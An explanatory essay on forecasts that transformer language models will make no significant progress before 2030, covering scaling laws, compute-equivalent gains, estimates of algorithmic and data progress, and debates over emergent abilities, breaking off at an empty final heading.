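# Forecasts of no significant transformer progress before 2030, and what counts as a qualitative capability advance

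## The forecast and the ideas it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly share one neural network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. These models have improved fast, and a good part of the improvement has come from bigger computers and longer training. Some people forecast that before 2030 transformers will make no significant progress beyond what more compute and training produce. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Forecasters usually choose 2030 because the present growth in spending and electricity use would be hard to sustain much longer.

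The sentence describes a type of claim and doesn't quote anyone. The closest published claim is probably in a post by Thane Ruthenis, *A Bear Case* (2025). Ruthenis expected that even models some 1,000 and 10,000 times larger, which OpenAI might train by 2029, would bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps, but nothing paradigm-shifting". This is more pessimistic than the forecast about how much scale itself will help. But Ruthenis was more optimistic about new ideas. He thought that someone would find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s but "possibly tomorrow", and that a slight change to the existing design might be enough.

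### What a transformer does

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the transformer again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

Within a run, the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For every position i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It compares the query with the key of each position j up to i, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

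aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and m runs over the same positions as j. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In "Maria put down her violin and the bow", the position of "bow" can give a large weight to "violin", so its vector comes to represent the stick rather than the weapon. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The model's parameters are the numbers that define these computations, and modern models have billions of them or more.

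A single run of a transformer involves a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question. The essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* gives this as part of the reason GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could not divide large numbers when answering directly. A chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and reads back before it answers, allows more computation because writing it takes additional runs.

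### What training and scale buy

Pretraining sets the network's parameters. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in an enormous body of text, and the training program checks the probability p given to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next batch of text.

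Unlike pretraining, which gives a model examples, reinforcement learning gives it a goal. The program isn't told which actions to take and must discover by trial which ones earn the most reward, according to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a NUS News report on a lecture by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text. The model might write many solutions to a mathematics problem while a checker marks each one, and the training program then makes the successful attempts more probable. Reasoning models are language models that have learned in this way to use long chains of thought.

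In a June 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, described what reasoning models added. A person needs a scratchpad to multiply two five-digit numbers, and early models had none. They couldn't copy one from the internet, because people publish their conclusions and keep most of the working in their heads. The model had to learn for itself how to produce a useful chain of thought.

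Generating that extra text uses inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer rather than to train. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses roughly a hundred times as much as one that writes only the answer. Developers can therefore get better answers from a model by using more inference compute, without changing its parameters.

Scaling means using more compute, data or parameters with the method unchanged. McGrew described the returns to pretraining as log-linear, which one can write as

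ability ≈ a + b·log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, b, so equal steps in ability need ever larger steps in spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a research group's projection from 2025, put the largest models of 2030 at 1,000 times the compute of the largest then in existence, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. On McGrew's rule that is three more steps of size b. Whether three steps amount to a lot depends on what "ability" measures, and here Ruthenis had a fair objection. The well-established scaling laws are about perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and usefulness need not rise along with it.

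The forecast's exemption for "more training" is also unclear in scope. It clearly covers pretraining the same network on more text. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is training too, but McGrew called it a new technique and counted it among the few basic ideas in the field. A forecaster who exempts it as more training has ruled out in advance that reasoning models could count as progress in method. The same problem arises with the many smaller improvements that get better results from a given amount of compute. Researchers convert these into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra compute the old method would have needed to match the new one.

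### Four claims that people run together

Someone who predicts that transformers will stall before 2030 may mean any of these:

- (a) The best AI systems will still be transformers.
- (b) Capabilities will plateau.
- (c) Capabilities will rise, but only through more compute and training.
- (d) There will be no human-level general AI, usually abbreviated AGI.

Claim (c) is the closest to the forecast as worded above, but much of the published argument is about the other three.

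Claim (a) is only about design. Metaculus users have been forecasting a version of it since July 2020, in *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020). In two snapshots, they gave probabilities of 90% and 94% that transformer-derived designs would still lead language modelling in December 2025. Someone could have been certain of that without knowing how good the systems would be. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, and according to McGrew, the whole line of models from GPT-3 to the reasoning models of 2025 is based on transformers.

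McGrew takes (a) much further. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 will name language models with transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning as the fundamental concepts, with images and other media worked in along the way, and that "we're not going to see any new trends beyond those". His evidence was his memory of 2020, when GPT-3 had just finished training and the plan was already fairly obvious to people inside OpenAI: much larger pretraining, then models that handle images and eventually operate a computer, with early experiments in spending more compute on answers. The work on reasoning began in earnest in 2021. Carrying out the plan took years, but in his view it required no new fundamental ideas. This is one insider's recollection, and a laboratory that follows its own plan is not well placed to notice what the plan left out.

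In the same interview, McGrew said "There's not a wall here" and expected progress to keep feeling as fast as it had for five years, although his sentence could be mistaken for a stagnation forecast out of context. Even (c) is too strict to describe his view, since he thought better architectures were the main way to improve pretraining in 2025 and expected a great deal from refining known ideas. The only slowdown he predicted was in reasoning. The most interesting change between OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and o3, released in April 2025, was that the model could use tools while it reasoned. Everyone had seen that step coming, but he expected the next ones to be harder to find.

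Brian Chau's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* (2023), written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, is a plain case of (b). Chau wrote that "AI progress in general is slowing down or close to slowing down" and that economic forecasts should assume capabilities close to those of the time. He also put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%, so he holds (d) as well.

Chau first argued that neural networks had sped up largely because chips and low-level code came to do their repetitive arithmetic in parallel, and that programmers can remove most of that inefficiency only once. After that, he expected cost to limit progress. He cited an estimate from the analysts SemiAnalysis that training a model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and training one with ten trillion about $30 billion, a hundredfold rise in price for a tenfold rise in size. But he granted that better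 architectures could raise this limit, and that growth in one area sometimes makes up for a slowdown in another. His argument therefore shows that making models larger gets expensive, but leaves open whether companies will pay or find a cheaper way to make progress. The forecast is also hard to score because its claims cover different periods. The list *2023 in AI predictions* files Chau's statement under 2043, the date of the AGI estimate, but his claim about slowing down was about the present, and he expected existing methods to stagnate within ten years.

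Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees with (a), at least in the long run. In the lecture that NUS News reported, he predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation of the world". The phrase "dead end", often associated with him, appears in the headline of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. In the interview itself, he put it more mildly, saying that he expected systems able to learn from experience to appear, and that these might far outperform language models and scale further. He argued that a language model learns from what people wrote and never from the consequences of its own actions. It stops learning altogether once its makers release it. As he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), "the weights never change" (weights are another name for parameters).

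It is less clear how soon he expects the change. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him, with some words missing, as saying that language models will not typify the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade". This could mean that they will lead for at most another ten years, and so may well still lead in 2030, or that more than ten years will pass in which they do not lead. In 2025 he thought superintelligent agents were several decades away, while in 2026 he hoped to have a much better method of continual learning within a couple of years.

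"Language model" and "transformer" also mean different things. Patel took Sutton's position to require a new architecture. But Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, said that their learning algorithms could go into a large language model, as long as the model was trained with them from the start. Such a system might keep the transformer's attention layers and change only how its parameters are learned. It would support Sutton's position without refuting (a).

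Claim (d) has its own literature, including the post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, which argues for it directly. The post's reasons include AI's small visible effect on productivity, its failure to replace human translators and the slow progress of self-driving cars. All of these could be true even while capabilities improve steadily. Conversely, the "plateau-ist" of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* expects language models to level off before they transform the world, but another kind of system could still transform it.

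The table gives, for each claim, a course of events in which it alone comes true.

| Claim about the years to 2030 | True, with the other three false, if | Who has said something like it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The best systems are still transformers | New training methods take transformers to human level | Metaculus users, for 2025; McGrew, up to 2035. Sutton expects language models to lose the lead, at an uncertain date |
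| (b) Capabilities plateau | A new design reaches human level early, and nobody then improves on it | Chau, in 2023 |
| (c) Capabilities rise only through compute and training | An existing rival to the transformer overtakes it through scale alone and reaches human level | McGrew comes near, but allows for better architectures |
| (d) No human-level general AI | A new design takes the lead and keeps improving through new methods, but falls short | *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*; Chau, at over 95% up to 2043 |

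Some of these futures are far-fetched, but they show that evidence against one claim may not weaken the others. Only (b) and (c) contradict each other. A person could consistently hold (a), (c) and (d) together, and many sceptics seem to.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The forecast period is well under way, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best models reached 94% by September, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026). *2025 in AI predictions* listed 37.2% as the best score at the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning across many disciplines; *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2%, with the help of tools. *Why would you ruin your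 career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had that month published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of the forecast might no longer hold. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has moved a long way toward doing so. This evidence comes close to refuting (b), if (b) is read as a claim that progress had already stopped. It is much weaker evidence against (c), because we can't tell from a score how much of it came from scale and how much from better methods.

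Choosing between the remaining claims requires a definition of a significant or qualitative gain, a way to test a forecast that no such gain will occur, and evidence of how accurate past forecasts of this kind have been.

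## Separating better methods from more compute and training

Claim (c), that capabilities will rise only through compute and training, is about causes. Testing it means comparing two models and estimating how much of the newer one's advantage the older method would have delivered with the same compute. Researchers have a standard calculation for this, which works well for a single method at a single scale but much less well for the progress of a whole field.

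### The scaling law and the compute-equivalent gain

When researchers train one kind of network at many sizes, its loss on unseen text usually follows a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model gets, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute.

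With returns this slow, a small improvement in loss is worth a lot of compute. Suppose that a new method cuts the reducible loss by 10%. The old method would need g times as much compute to get the same result, where

A·(gC)^(−α) = 0.9·A·C^(−α)

A and C cancel, so the compute-equivalent gain is g = (1/0.9)^(1/α) = (1/0.9)^20, or about 8. It is very sensitive to measurement error. If the true cut were 8% instead of 10%, the gain would be about 5, and if it were 12%, the gain would be about 13.

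In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to benchmark scores. They compared a model's scores with and without the new method at the same training compute, C, then estimated C′, the training compute needed to reach the higher score without the new method. The gain is C′/C. They used compute as a common unit because five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress.

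### Why one number can mislead

The 10% example assumed that the new method helps equally at every scale. Some methods make the curve steeper instead. Suppose two methods perform equally at a reference amount of compute, but the new one has an exponent of 0.06 and the old one 0.05. At x times the reference compute, the new method's reducible loss is multiplied by x^(−0.06). The old method needs x^1.2 times the reference compute to reach the same loss, because (x^1.2)^(−0.05) = x^(−0.06). The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, x^1.2 / x = x^0.2.

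So the gain grows with compute, from 1 at the reference compute to about 4 at 1,000 times that amount and about 16 at a million times. A laboratory that tried the method at the reference compute would see no benefit and might drop it.

Even the definition of the gain starts to matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the old method's compute and measures how much less the new method needs to match it. In the same example, this definition gives a gain of x^(1/6), which is about 3.2 at 1,000 times the reference and 10 at a million times.

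A steeper curve also makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly between the method and compute. Suppose that a developer adopts the new method and increases compute a millionfold, which cuts the reducible loss to 44% of its starting value. Compute alone would have cut it to 50%, and the new method alone, at the reference scale, would have changed nothing. If we add the compute first, the method gets credit for the drop from 50% to 44%. If we add the method first, it gets no credit, because part of the improvement comes from combining the two. A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order of adding the factors. Here it would credit the method with a twelfth of the improvement, measured in logarithms, but another convention for sharing credit would give a different answer.

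### An estimate from 231 published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard bodies of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Their version of the scaling law splits compute into the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, since training takes roughly 6ND operations:

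L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" assumes that better methods act like multiplying the number of parameters and the amount of training data by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. A model from 2020 would then perform like a bigger model from 2015. The paper tests about 90 versions of this statistical model. In its preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

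From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times. Developers' actual compute grew about a million times in the same period, so compute contributed more, accounting for 60–95% of the improvement in a Shapley calculation. The switch to transformers gave a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues pointed out that nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times, and that larger computers and better methods had arrived in the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the study, made a more damaging criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), where he wrote that the fit's assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time is "clearly false".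 Parker Whitfill had argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of collecting old results. They mainly compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer's attention can access any earlier position directly.

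The researchers trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted exponents relating the remaining, reducible loss to compute: 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. At 2017 compute levels, the advantage was about 77-fold.

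By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues trained a "retro" transformer without four of the refinements made after 2017, its exponent, 0.089, was almost the same as the modern transformer's. The gains from different improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold gain at small scale, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9-fold.

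The benefit of one later change, in how to allocate compute, did grow with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to add parameters. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 corrected this and recommended increasing parameters and training text in equal proportion. The two recipes perform about equally at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but the Chinchilla recipe has a growing advantage at larger scales.

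Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with Kaplan-style transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might give a gain of about 20-fold.

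Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without new inventions. If developers invent nothing new and train one modern design on more compute each year, its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage keeps widening, while its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant. Ho and colleagues' steady rate may therefore be largely the delayed benefit of two old inventions, and a forecaster who holds (c) can consistently accept a measured rate of severalfold a year.

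The exact total is unreliable. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM. Even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 instead of 3,360 if the true gap between the exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The first version of the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and gave a figure of more than 20,000, which people still cite. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at scale than transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap between them. But that gap widened within the measured range, so the dependence on scale looks real.

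### How much the transformer has improved since 2017

People who follow the field closely disagree about how much the transformer itself has improved. Some estimate the gain from better designs at about 5 to 20 times, and others at well over 1,000 times.

Gundlach and colleagues' results favour the low range. Their total gain of 3,360-fold includes a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs, which leaves a factor of about 9.5 for everything since, up to 2023. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), estimated that the core learning method had probably improved less than 10-fold since 2018. He relied heavily on the same experiments, so his estimate adds little independent support.

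The figure may be too low for the largest models. It includes only a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one paper that found a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 times at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with compute. Replacing the 2 with those numbers would raise the total since 2017 to between 30 and 100.

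Another check comes from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) calculates that the improvement since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 30 times by 2026, with the text and the model size held fixed. Almost all the recent savings came from doing fewer operations rather than running them faster. This figure may overstate the improvement in methods, because some winning tricks are specific to the contest and don't carry over to larger models.

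The figures in the thousands are harder to defend. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which was close to the best model of its day, with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP and a fairly conventional design. If published improvements had together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, and Llama used perhaps a factor of 5 of that, someone could have matched it with a two-hundredth of the compute, for around $300,000. None of the several capable teams with that much money did so.

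Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods gave a gain of about 4 times a year, which would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years. Byrnes suspected that some of this gain was double-counted. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the new connections between them, and then gets back to 60% through clever programming. An engineer might record a gain of 1.5 times from better methods, while an outsider would see only more compute. Multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice. But Amodei may also have been counting data or unpublished methods, and he knows far more about training these models than Byrnes, who has never trained one.

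I therefore think "5 to 20 times" fairly summarizes the gains from published changes in design and training recipe, measured by how well a model predicts text, with a real chance of larger gains at the largest scales. The range leaves out improvements in data and everything that happens after pretraining, so it is a poor measure of overall progress since 2017.

### Data and training after pretraining

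Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from better data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained many combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model.

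Together, the two changes produced about a 15-fold gain, based on their joint rate of 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44-fold gain found by multiplying their separate effects. Patel and Han also warned against concluding that work on the models had mattered little. They thought its main value was making larger amounts of compute usable at all, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. A comparison at fixed compute doesn't measure that benefit.

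The gains from better data may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites a paper finding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. Gundlach questioned the gains for a different reason, noting that the original GPT-2 went over a small collection of text many times, so some of the apparent gain from better text comes from using text better. He estimated the gain from quality alone at about 2 to 4 times.

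After pretraining, developers adjust a model further and build tools around it. Davidson and colleagues reviewed these techniques in 2023, using other people's published results. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to call a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute.

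These gains are narrow. Training GPT-3 on human examples and preferences, which produced InstructGPT, improved instruction-following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times would have, but brought no gain on many standard language tests. Some methods also need much more computation to run. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and most were lower bounds. The review still shows that a model's loss at the end of pretraining may not reflect much of the improvement that users see.

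### Estimates of the yearly rate

Recent estimates mostly use broader measures than loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. It estimates how strongly the time horizon responds to compute when methods stay the same, subtracts the effect of compute growth, and attributes the remainder to better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and tracks how much training compute it takes to reach a given score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute up to that date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and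 focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Retrained recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach | Training to a fixed loss, with the same text and model size | 1.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Four pooled estimates, mainly of running costs | 2.5 (range 1.5 to 7.5) |
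| Ho and colleagues | Published losses, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Remainder after compute, in length of tasks | 3.5 (2 to 37) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute to reach a fixed capability | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including training after pretraining | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute to catch up with earlier models | 16 to 60 |

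The two lowest figures come from experiments that retrained models on a small scale. They are the cleanest, but they omit most of what happens after pretraining and any benefit that appears only in large models. The highest figures depend on estimates of compute that companies don't publish, and sometimes on very few models, which can distort the result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. Ho remarked that, taken literally, this means efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

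*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* distinguishes between using less compute to reach the same capability and getting more capability from the same compute. The forecast is about the best systems, so the second kind of progress matters more here. A small company that matches last year's best model with less compute, perhaps by training on that model's outputs, may not have found anything that would improve this year's best model.

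### Whether the forecast can exclude compute and training

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so its apparent efficiency depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, which looks like a gain of more than 30 times. But the student could not have existed without the teacher, and training both took 103% of the teacher's compute for a slightly worse result. Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, raises the same problem.

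Reinforcement learning is a form of training, yet it produced reasoning models, which Forethought considers probably the largest single leap of recent years. It also seems to work badly in small models, which succeed too rarely to learn much, although nobody has measured how its gains vary with compute.

Longer inference also adds compute, but a model has to be able to benefit from it. GPT-3 would have gained little from writing 20,000 tokens before each answer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. That ability came from a method, although the extra compute itself counts as scale.

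Researchers often find new methods through large experiments. The error in Kaplan's recipe did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". According to Forethought, more compute lets researchers find new methods because the methods' advantage becomes too big to miss. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

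Some ways of drawing the line therefore make the forecast true by definition. One is to exclude any gain that needed more compute, either to work or to be discovered. That would exclude almost everything, including most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which was small at small scale. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that deep learning's improvement was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". A compute-equivalent gain measures better use of hardware, so this statement counts better methods as hardware progress. In a discussion of *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, its author, who expects language models to stall, concedes that "basically any architecture is technically sufficient if you scale it up enough". Someone who believes that could attribute any advance by 2030 to scale.

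Excluding anything that involves training would be nearly as bad, since it would rule out both reasoning models and the kind of new learning algorithm Sutton hopes for.

A forecaster can instead count only changes to the network's design. This is testable, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers would clearly have counted. But, like claim (a), it leaves open how much systems improve through data and reinforcement learning.

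The most defensible way to separate better methods from more compute and training is to compare later methods with a fixed recipe at equal total compute. The recipe should be the best method known when the forecast is made, including its data and reinforcement learning. The total should include the compute spent on teacher models, synthetic data and each answer. Under this rule, running the old recipe for longer counts as scale and changing it counts as method, regardless of who funded the experiments. The recipe needs to be current because, measured against an older baseline such as LSTMs, progress would appear to continue even if no one developed new methods.

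By this standard, a 2019 forecast of no significant progress would have failed if it had counted a gain of, say, 5 times as significant. Patel and Han's figure of 15 times comes from a comparison against a fixed recipe, although the comparison is small and counts only training compute. The time-horizon data support the same conclusion less directly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a time horizon that has grown about 6.9 times a year since 2023 and attributes 46% of this growth, measured in logarithms, to software, with a range of 31% to 71%. At 46%, better methods alone would have multiplied the time horizon by about 2.4 a year, and compute alone by about 2.8. The software share is again what remains after subtracting the estimated contribution of compute, so it includes the effect of any training compute that the estimates missed.

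Nobody will spend a billion dollars to train a model with an outdated recipe for comparison, so researchers must run the test at smaller scales and extrapolate. Extrapolating would undervalue an invention like the transformer and might overvalue better text filtering, so results at several scales are far more informative than a result at one.

In some cases, the ratio may not exist. If the old method levels off before reaching some standard, more compute won't help, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined or, loosely speaking, infinite. Besides efficiency, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists algorithms that "enable qualitatively new capabilities", which could include such cases. A single advance of this kind would refute (c) more decisively than any finite gain.

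## What makes a capability gain qualitative

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a capability gain is "qualitative", or for the stricter question of whether the old method could have matched it with any amount of compute. People who use the word usually have one of five definitions in mind, and these conflict in important cases, including the transformer itself. A forecaster who leaves the word undefined can usually choose a definition afterwards that makes the forecast correct.

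### An ability that appears with scale

The best-known definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As compute increases, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. On arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2×10²² FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose similarly at 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

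Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is p^L. For 20-token answers, the score rises from 12% to 36% to 82% as per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls much more gradually, from 2 to 1 to 0.2. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, the score is 0.08%, so a 200-question test would probably record zero and the model would appear to lack the ability.

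Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit or none on a multiple-choice question. Finally, they created a jump of their own in some small image-compression networks. The networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a cutoff they had picked.

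But users care about whole answers. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong token may not run. In the example, raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors per answer on average, but it raises the share of fully correct answers from about one in eight to about four in five. Schaeffer and colleagues partly granted this, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They also said they had not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their objection therefore helps explain the sudden change in the model's usefulness but does not rule it out. Anyone tracking per-token accuracy could have seen the change coming. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that rises smoothly on a finer measure should still count as emergent.

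Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to test models at many points in training. When they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option, performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. They proposed calling an ability emergent if only models with lower loss have it, whatever their size. This matters for claim (c) because better methods, like more compute, can lower the loss.

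Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that chance plays a large part in these jumps. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models that differed only in their random starting point split into a successful cluster and a failed one, even when error was measured on a continuous scale. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so whether their graph shows a jump or a smooth line may depend on which runs they happened to get.

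These sudden changes can have a real cause inside the network. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The ability arrived abruptly, when several parts of the attention mechanism began attending to the right earlier tokens. Copying these attention patterns into the last saved version before the jump recovered most of the ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of check, along with changing the metric, the prompt and the portion of the data examined.

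### Whether anyone can predict an emergent ability

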